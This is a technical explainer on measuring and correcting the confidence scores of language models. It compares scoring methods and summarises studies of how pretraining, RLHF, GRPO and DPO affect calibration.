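Here $\ell$ is a permitted answer, $G_\ell$ is the set of all strings with the same meaning (including $\ell$), and $x$ is the prompt. The competition cannot change the chosen answer if the total probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two permitted answers. In the battery example, "negative" had 0.52, "neutral" 0.08 and "positive" 0.05, with 0.35 on other tokens. Even if all 0.35 belonged to synonyms of "neutral", "negative" would still lead by 0.52 to 0.43. The confidence is much less certain than the choice, because the probability of a negative answer could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.87.

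Even after synonyms are merged, a token's probability measures how likely it is to come next in the text, not whether the answer is true. Suppose 30% of the texts that contain "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model that predicts text perfectly would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, although that answer is always wrong. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning then change the token probabilities. Any score from such a model therefore has to be tested against the model's actual accuracy.

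### Five ways to get a score

The five common methods need different kinds of access to the model. Three use log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the token probabilities.

| Method | Access needed | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an option letter | log-probabilities of the letters | 1 |
| Label scoring | log-probabilities of every token in each label | 1 per label, or 1 in total if every label is a single token |
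| Self-evaluation: probability of "True" | log-probabilities of "True" and "False" | 2 |
| Share of sampled answers with the same meaning | text only | often 10, plus calls to compare the answers |
| Verbalised confidence | text only | 1 or 2 |

The option-letter method lists the permitted answers as A, B, C and so on, and compares the probabilities of those letters as the next token. Each letter is one token with one usual spelling, so synonyms and answer length don't distort the comparison. But the model must connect each letter with its answer, and some models do this badly. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, tested the method on BioMistral, a biomedical model with 7 billion parameters, using sentences that each belonged to one of five classes. In five of nine usable configurations, the model chose the same letter for all 2,000 sentences. Rasmussen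 and Qin could not tell whether the cause was the prompt, a preference for certain letters or something else, and switched to label scoring.

### Label scoring and the length problem

Label scoring appends each permitted answer to the prompt and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the label $y$. Dividing each product by the total over all labels gives probabilities that sum to one. In practice, programs add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, which is why papers call this summed scoring.

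Each extra token can only lower the product of a label's token probabilities, so longer labels are at a disadvantage. A common response is to average the log-probabilities per token. Suppose one label is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another has three tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The products are 0.2 and 0.6³ = 0.216, so after normalising over the two labels, the second gets 0.216/0.416 = 0.52. With the same model and prompt, averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating gives 0.2 and 0.6, so the second label gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the first label had a probability of 0.25, it would have the higher score under the product, at 0.54, but the second label would have the higher score under the average, at 0.71.

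Only the product can be interpreted as a probability, namely the probability that the model would write a particular label given that it writes one of the permitted ones. Averaging is a rule of thumb that became standard because it often improves accuracy. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues found that averaging raised accuracy on HellaSWAG from 57.6% to 77.2% but lowered it on a set of easy school science questions from 73.5% to 67.0%.

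If every label has n tokens, averaging the token log-probabilities is the same as temperature scaling with T = n. The summed log-probability of label k acts as its logit $z_k$, and the average is $z_k/n$. Three-token labels therefore get a temperature of 3, whether or not the model is overconfident. When the lengths differ, each label has its own divisor, so averaging can also change the order of the labels.

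In their main experiment, from August 2026, Rasmussen and Qin compared BioMistral with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general instruction-tuned model of the same size. Both models labeled sentences from medical abstracts as BACKGROUND, OBJECTIVE, METHODS, RESULTS or CONCLUSIONS. Each label is three to five tokens long. The researchers ran both models with two prompts at three levels of numerical precision, which made six matched conditions, and used the same 2,000 test sentences in each.

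| Model | Mean ECE, summed scores | Mean ECE, per-token scores | Temperatures fitted to summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.097 | 0.290 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.096 | 2.23 to 4.64 |

BioMistral was better calibrated than Mistral-7B-Instruct in all six conditions with summed scores, but worse in all six with per-token scores. The ranking also reversed under NLL and the Brier score, so ECE's binning did not cause the reversal. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

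The fitted temperatures suggest an explanation that Rasmussen and Qin also raise. Averaging over three to five tokens works roughly like a temperature of 3 to 5, which is close to what the overconfident Mistral-7B-Instruct needed but far too high for BioMistral, which it would make underconfident. They did not fit a temperature to the per-token scores, so the question remains open, but their results with summed scores are consistent with this explanation. After temperature scaling, ECE was 0.061 to 0.105 for BioMistral and 0.066 to 0.098 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, on a small test set of 200 sentences. Most of the difference between the two models was probably in sharpness, which a single fitted temperature corrects.

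The study has other weaknesses. An automated search chose the two prompts using examples from the test data and an early, faulty version of the scoring program. Mistral-7B-Instruct ran without the chat format it was trained on. These problems make the absolute figures unreliable, but they cast less doubt on the reversal because both scoring rules used the same prompts and sentences.

Using labels with equal numbers of tokens would avoid much of the length problem. With summed scores, all the models did worst on CONCLUSIONS, the longest label. A length penalty would produce this result, but conclusions may also be harder to recognise.

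### Biased labels and contextual calibration

Label scores also depend on which labels are common and where they appear in the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied prompts that contain a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative". They found three biases in GPT-3:

- It favours labels that are frequent among the examples.
- It favours labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive examples followed by one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.
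- It favours words that are common in its pretraining data. On a balanced set of encyclopaedia topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Reordering four examples changed the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model could often still separate positive from negative reviews, but its scores were shifted towards one label. With one prompt that favoured "Positive", raising the threshold for that label from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given an accuracy of 94%.

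Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without labelled data. The system runs the prompt with an empty input such as "N/A" in place of the review, then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty input. In their example, "N/A" got 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative". If a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive", the ratios are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05. Rescaling them to sum to one gives "Positive" a probability of 0.48, so the predicted label changes to "Negative". Zhao and colleagues average over three kinds of empty input to make the estimate steadier.

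Dividing a probability by a constant is the same as subtracting a constant from its logarithm. Contextual calibration is therefore vector scaling with every multiplier fixed at 1 and the constants taken from the empty input instead of a calibration set. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues take the word "calibration" from measuring instruments, and they point out that matching confidence to accuracy is a different goal. Their method shifts the scores without changing their spread, so an overconfident model with no bias stays just as overconfident. It also assumes that an empty input should make all labels equally likely, which would be wrong for the complaint detector, where only one message in ten is a complaint.

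Holtzman and colleagues use a similar division against competition between wordings. They divide each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text such as "the answer is:",

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is the neutral text. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and offers "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. Suppose the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.001, and that of "puddle" from 0.0004 to 0.004. "Puddle" is still the more probable string, but the ratios are 100 and 10, so the rare phrase wins.

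For the largest GPT-3 model, ranking answers by this ratio raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSWAG. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a probability of being correct, and a system that ranks answers this way still needs labelled data to turn the ratios into confidence scores.

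### Early results on question answering

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021), Jiang, Araki and colleagues used summed label scoring to test the calibration of T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering. Of these, only GPT-2 has no separate encoder. They concluded that the models were poorly calibrated. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, for example, a T5 model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00.

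| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 0.313 | 0.231 |
| T5, fine-tuned on question answering | 0.769 | 0.095 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.662 | 0.166 |
| GPT-2 large, fine-tuned | 0.414 | 0.243 |

The ECE of 0.095 looks moderate, but Jiang and colleagues count every candidate answer, including the ones the model rejects. Suppose a model is always certain and is right on 77% of four-option questions. Its chosen answers are off by 0.23, and its rejected answers, which get a confidence of 0, are correct about 8% of the time. Ordinary ECE would be 0.23, but the average over all the candidates is only 0.115. T5's 0.095 is therefore not much better than constant certainty, which fits their observation that most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. (The number of options varied between their data sets, so this is only a rough comparison.)

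The wording of an answer also affects its probability. For a question about a character who had practised for months, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. Summing the probabilities of several machine-made paraphrases for each answer lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a further-tuned T5 model from 0.057 to 0.051, and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder set of questions. Wording therefore caused some of the error, but only a small part. Temperature scaling lowered ECE more on both sets, to 0.075 on the harder one.

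### Self-evaluation

Label scoring works only with a list of permitted answers. For free text, a system can let the model answer first, and then ask it in a second call whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of a positive reply. *EpiCaR* (2026), which applies the method to reasoning problems, writes it as

$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x, r, \hat{y})}{P(\text{yes} \mid x, r, \hat{y}) + P(\text{no} \mid x, r, \hat{y})}$$

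where $r$ is the model's written reasoning and $\hat{y}$ is its answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. This turns an answer of any length into a choice between two short words, so the length and wording of the answer no longer enter the formula directly. The biases towards particular labels remain, since a model may favour "yes" whatever the answer. *EpiCaR* calls the result verbalised confidence, but the number comes from token probabilities and not from the model's text, so it needs the same access as label scoring.

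In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, with a version that uses the probability of "True". This score had a higher calibration error than the share of sampled answers on all three question sets, for example 0.312 against 0.256 on science questions. The result is weak evidence against the method itself, because the model's provider did not give them log-probabilities and they had to estimate the probability of "True" from repeated replies.

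### Sampled answers and semantic calibration

Another way to handle free text is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. If seven of ten answers mean "the United States", in whatever wording, the confidence is 0.7. The share is an estimate of the probability that the model gives to a meaning $m$, which is the sum over all its wordings:

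$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \in m} P(y \mid x)$$

A model is semantically calibrated if the probability of its most probable meaning matches how often that meaning is correct. For example, among the questions where that probability is 0.7, the meaning should be correct 70% of the time. Semantic calibration does not measure whether the model's choice between "USA" and "United States" matches how often people write each.

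Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a typical sampling error of about 0.15 when the true probability is 0.7. Using the largest group's share as the score also biases it upward. If two meanings are equally probable, the larger group's share averages 0.62 in ten samples and 0.59 in twenty, instead of 0.5. Tian and colleagues tried twenty samples with GPT-3.5 and found no meaningful improvement in calibration, so this bias was probably not the main source of error there.

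The grouping step adds its own errors. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to check whether two answers were equivalent. If four of ten answers are "USA" and three are "United States", failing to match them lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.4. The confidence also depends on the sampling temperature. Near zero, all ten answers are nearly identical, so the confidence is close to 1 for every question.

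For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, sampling has a particular advantage. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the next-token probability of B is close to 1, even if another attempt would have ended with C. The model's overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

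Suppose a model reasons before answering, and 60% of its attempts lead to B and 40% to C, each with a final-token probability of 0.99. The overall probability of B is then about 0.6, much lower than the token probability in any single response that answers B. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible reasoning, so the simplest way to estimate the overall probability is to sample repeatedly. Ten samples require generating ten long responses instead of one.

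### Verbalised confidence

Verbalised confidence is the easiest score to get, because the prompt just asks the model to give a probability along with its answer. That number is generated text, and the softmax does not tie it to the probability of the answer. But Tian and colleagues found that it was often better calibrated than the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. They tested five chat models on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The "four guesses" columns are for a prompt that asks for four answers with a probability for each, and the system uses the most probable one. Tian and colleagues define ECE with squared gaps, so these figures can be compared with each other but not with ordinary ECEs.

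| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | TriviaQA, four guesses | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | SciQ, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

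A single stated probability had the lower error in eight of the ten comparisons. Asking for four guesses made a large difference on SciQ, which Tian and colleagues compare to the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking for written reasoning before the answer did not help. Even the better methods did poorly on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's error was 0.445 with sampling, 0.350 with one stated probability and 0.198 with four guesses.

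The baseline was the sampled share throughout, although later papers often cite this work as a comparison with token probabilities, which most of these models did not provide. For the Claude models, the default settings excluded the least likely tokens, which probably made the ten answers more alike and the baseline more overconfident. The Brier scores are less favourable to stated confidence than the ECEs. After temperature scaling, the sampled share had a lower Brier score than a single stated probability for four of the five models on TriviaQA, but for only one on SciQ and none on TruthfulQA.

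Models can also output confidence as a phrase, such as "almost certain" or "likely". Tian and colleagues converted these phrases to numbers in two ways. One used a survey of 123 people. The other used the accuracy observed for each phrase on a calibration set, which is histogram binning with phrases as the bins. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, the error was 0.166 with the survey values and 0.064 with the calibration-set values.

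*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, each asked three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%.

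Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This baseline is strong because the squared error is small when confidence and accuracy are both low. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so doing worse than the baseline doesn't prove that a model was badly calibrated. Flash-Lite's 0.367 is still poor, since stating 50% for every answer would have given 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

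Three of the 15 entries are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort, which allows a cleaner comparison. The score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. More reasoning seems to help up to a point, but the improvement could come from better accuracy rather than better confidence scores. On the unknowable questions, the models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Verbalised confidence is therefore not always too high either. The test doesn't cover the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations.

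Small models are much worse at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentage does. Because that percentage is nearly always the same, recalibrating it could do little more than replace it with the model's average accuracy.

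Such concentrated scores are also hard to correct through training in reasoning models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that state a confidence after their reasoning and answer. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model produces during training, and a model that writes 95% nearly every time rarely produces a 60% that could earn a better reward. The paper's solution is to fine-tune the model on more varied confidence values before reinforcement learning.

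### What providers expose

The choice of method increasingly depends on what the provider allows. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit and use all five methods, but the newest commercial models often return only text.

| Provider | Log-probabilities | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | no | fixed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | no | fixed |
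| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | adjustable |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | no, according to forum posts | adjustable |

OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 says that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities or a custom temperature. The entries for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month, do not mention either feature. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main interface, lists no field for log-probabilities or temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5, like the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, rejects any request with a non-default temperature.

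Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini and then seems to have withdrawn them for its 3.X models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them in July 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Developers received values only for the chosen token and its top alternatives, so a label outside that short list had no score. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now returned an error. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug. The reply said it was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The thread doesn't identify the replier as a Google employee, but Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a Japanese-language guide to Gemini's generation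 settings, is consistent with the reply because it describes the temperature setting and lists none for log-probabilities.

If a model returns only text, users can still get a confidence score from the share of sampled answers that agree, from verbalised confidence, or, for questions with a closed list of answers, from a separate decision model. Self-evaluation also remains possible if the system asks "True or False?" many times and counts the replies. If the sampling temperature is fixed, users can't make the sampled answers more varied, but they can still correct the scores with a calibration set, as they can with stated probabilities.

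## How pretraining and later training affect calibration

Pretraining a generative model on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then rewarding it for good ones. Base models are often well calibrated without any correction, while many post-trained models are overconfident, although some measurements on recent models show the opposite pattern. Much of the difference comes from what each stage optimises.

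### Why predicting tokens favours calibration

Pretraining minimises the NLL of the next token, and NLL is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that in many similar contexts a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, but that token comes next only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the token appears, the average loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 = 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6, the observed frequency, reduces the loss to 0.673. Changing any other score to match its observed frequency also lowers the loss, so a miscalibrated model always has a simple correction that would improve it. Long training on a huge amount of text should already have made that correction. Even a small model that predicts poorly is calibrated if no simple adjustment of its scores would lower its loss.

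Image classifiers minimise the same loss but are often miscalibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute this to when engineers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise, as it did for the ResNet that Guo and colleagues tracked.

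The argument only makes a model match the text it learned from, including any mistakes that are common in it.

### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated token probabilities don't obviously lead to calibrated confidence in answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and pretraining never scores its meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are still calibrated on the meaning of their answers.

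B-confidence-calibration generalises semantic calibration to any function B that sorts the possible answers to a question x into classes. For semantic calibration, B puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same class. Let k* be the most probable class and c its probability. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if c matches how often the correct answer belongs to k*. A model may be calibrated for one way of grouping answers but not for another.

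The explanation begins by linking this property to the loss. Take a correction that multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by $e^\tau$, where τ may depend on c, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It changes the loss on a question by

$$\log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - \tau\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct answer in } k^*]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the top class is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over questions with confidence c, the slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c minus the accuracy. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6 the slope is 0.1, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. The expression is convex, so when the slope is zero no value of τ helps. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every B.

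They then assume that pretraining leaves no improvement unused that the model could easily learn. What remains is to work out when the correction is easy to learn, and this is harder than for a classifier, because the model has to apply it one token at a time. Let g be the chance that an answer beginning with the tokens $z_1 \dots z_i$ ends up in the top class. The corrected probability of the token $z_i$ is proportional to

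$$p(z_i \mid x, z_1 \dots z_{i-1})\,\big(1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g(z_1 \dots z_i)\big)$$

To lower its confidence in Paris, the model has to make "Paris" less likely as a first token and "Rome" more likely. A first token like "The" could lead to either city, so the change in its probability depends on which city would probably follow. The model can make these adjustments only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing, but it doesn't have to identify the right answer.

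Researchers can test this condition without labelled answers. They sample a model's answers to many questions, then train a small LoRA adapter (a set of added weights) to output the final answers immediately, with the same frequencies as in the samples. If the adapter learns this easily, the model should be semantically calibrated. Only the link between calibration and loss is fully proved, while the other two steps rest on proofs of weaker statements.

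### Tests on 650 combinations

The theory predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training with other objectives, or when a model reasons at length before it answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

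The study used school maths problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA), with up to 10,000 questions from each set. The prompts contained five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths sets, written reasoning. For each question, the study sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. It then used smooth ECE to measure how closely the largest group's share of the answers matched its accuracy.

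| | Short answer or sentence | Reasoning first, maths only |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | nearly all well calibrated | underconfident |
| Post-trained models | many miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Whether the model answered in a word or a sentence also made little difference, as the theory implies if only the meaning matters.

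The adapter test used five sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, with all three answer styles. The adapters performed worst on the reasoning answers and on the smallest model's sentence answers, which also had high calibration error. This supports the theory, which the test could have contradicted. But the test produced only 15 data points, all from one model family, and the five reasoning results account for much of the pattern.

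The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, would be consistent with the theory. That is reasonable, but without an independent test of what counts as similar text, someone could easily excuse a failure on other questions by saying that they don't resemble the pretraining text.

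### Why rewards concentrate probability

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose that for some kind of question B is right 60% of the time and C is right 40% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which. NLL is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.6. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gives B with probability p, the expected reward is

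$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

which keeps rising until p = 1. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, gets there in small steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each question.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread of the scores.
4. It raises the probability of answers with a positive result and lowers the probability of the others.

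B earns more reward than C on average, so each round of training raises B's probability, even past 0.6. The model ends up always answering B, with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. This earns more reward than answering B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, which would be right only 52% of the time.

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $p_0$ is the starting model, $r(y)$ is the average reward for $y$, and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of B rises from 0.6 to 0.92. The penalty limits the miscalibration, but it doesn't make the probabilities match the frequencies.

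The grader can also bias a model towards confident answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a reward model that imitates human ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work in which reward models often scored confident responses higher, whether or not they were correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks that give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right then scores 0.25 on average, so developers who optimise for such benchmarks end up rewarding guesses.

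### Preference optimisation and supervised tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w)/p_0(y_w)}{p(y_l)/p_0(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that this is also a likelihood, but of the preferences instead of the answers. Suppose the starting model gives B and C equal probability and raters prefer B in 60% of pairs. The loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which makes B $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as C. With β = 0.1, that factor is 58, so B gets a probability of 0.98. The model now matches the raters' preference rate exactly, but its answer probabilities are far too extreme. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large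 Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of concentration "preference collapse" and identifies it as the cause of overconfidence after alignment.

Supervised instruction tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, but on example answers, so the argument for calibration still applies, with the examples in place of the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one with supervised tuning and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

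Supervised tuning can still harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found instruction tuning and synthetic data to be major causes of miscalibration. If the example answers come from a model that always answers B, a new model trained to match their frequencies will also learn to always answer B. Repeated passes over a small set of examples can also cause the overfitting that makes encoders overconfident.

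### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt listed the options before the model answered, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, even on difficult logic questions. Calibration improved with solved examples in the prompt and with model size, whereas the semantic calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured didn't depend on size. Changing the format by replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

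"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports what it calls a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration curves on three evaluations.

The formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model suggests why changing the temperature could undo the effect on the probabilities. If each answer's average reward rises in proportion to its log-probability under the starting model, training has the same effect as lowering that model's temperature. Dividing the logits by the right constant then reverses the change exactly. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in tests of gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. When the reward depends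 on other things, such as tone, no single temperature can reverse its effect. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature cannot fix.

In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training with reinforcement learning. The plots count rejected options too, as Jiang and colleagues did, which can keep the ECE small even when a model is badly overconfident. GPT-4 was right on about 85% of MMLU questions, and a model that was equally accurate but always certain would have an ECE of about 0.07 by this measure. If GPT-4's accuracy on the tested part was similar, its calibration error after post-training was about as large as if it had always been certain.

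### Recent models

Few outsiders can repeat the GPT-4 comparison on current commercial models because it requires the base model and its log-probabilities, so the recent evidence comes mainly from open-weight models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the calibration of six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, again using the probabilities of the option letters. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once with the chat format that marks user and assistant turns.

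| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Error rate, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

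Post-training raised the ECE of every model, by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. The last column shows roughly what the ECE would be if the model were always certain of its chosen answer. Both Gemma models come very close to it. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but an always-certain model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy could then reach only about 0.21, so the figures appear to use the chosen answer alone.)

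The chat format may matter because models rate their own answers more highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, the probability models gave to "True" was 0.16 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and the confidence they stated as a percentage was 0.18 higher. Calibration was also worse for answers in the assistant's turn, but the test exaggerates the difference. Models rate all four options for each question, and three of them are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence improves measured calibration.

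Overconfidence also appears in larger commercial models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report an ECE of 0.212 for GPT-4o on medical exam questions.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training combines several methods. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) follows one GRPO run that rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct maths answers. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and calibration error on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the rise in confidence is better evidence than the change in calibration error.

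Xie and colleagues trained the post-trained Qwen3-4B further on seven tasks in three ways, using the same training data each time. They measured confidence with label probabilities for classification and with the model's evaluation of its own answer for the other tasks.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
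| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the confidence scores less reliable. Both methods nevertheless lowered the ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and overconfident scores. That accounts for most of the change under GRPO and about two-thirds under DPO. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how GRPO affects a calibrated model. It does show that supervised training can repair a model's poor calibration, at least on tasks the training data cover.

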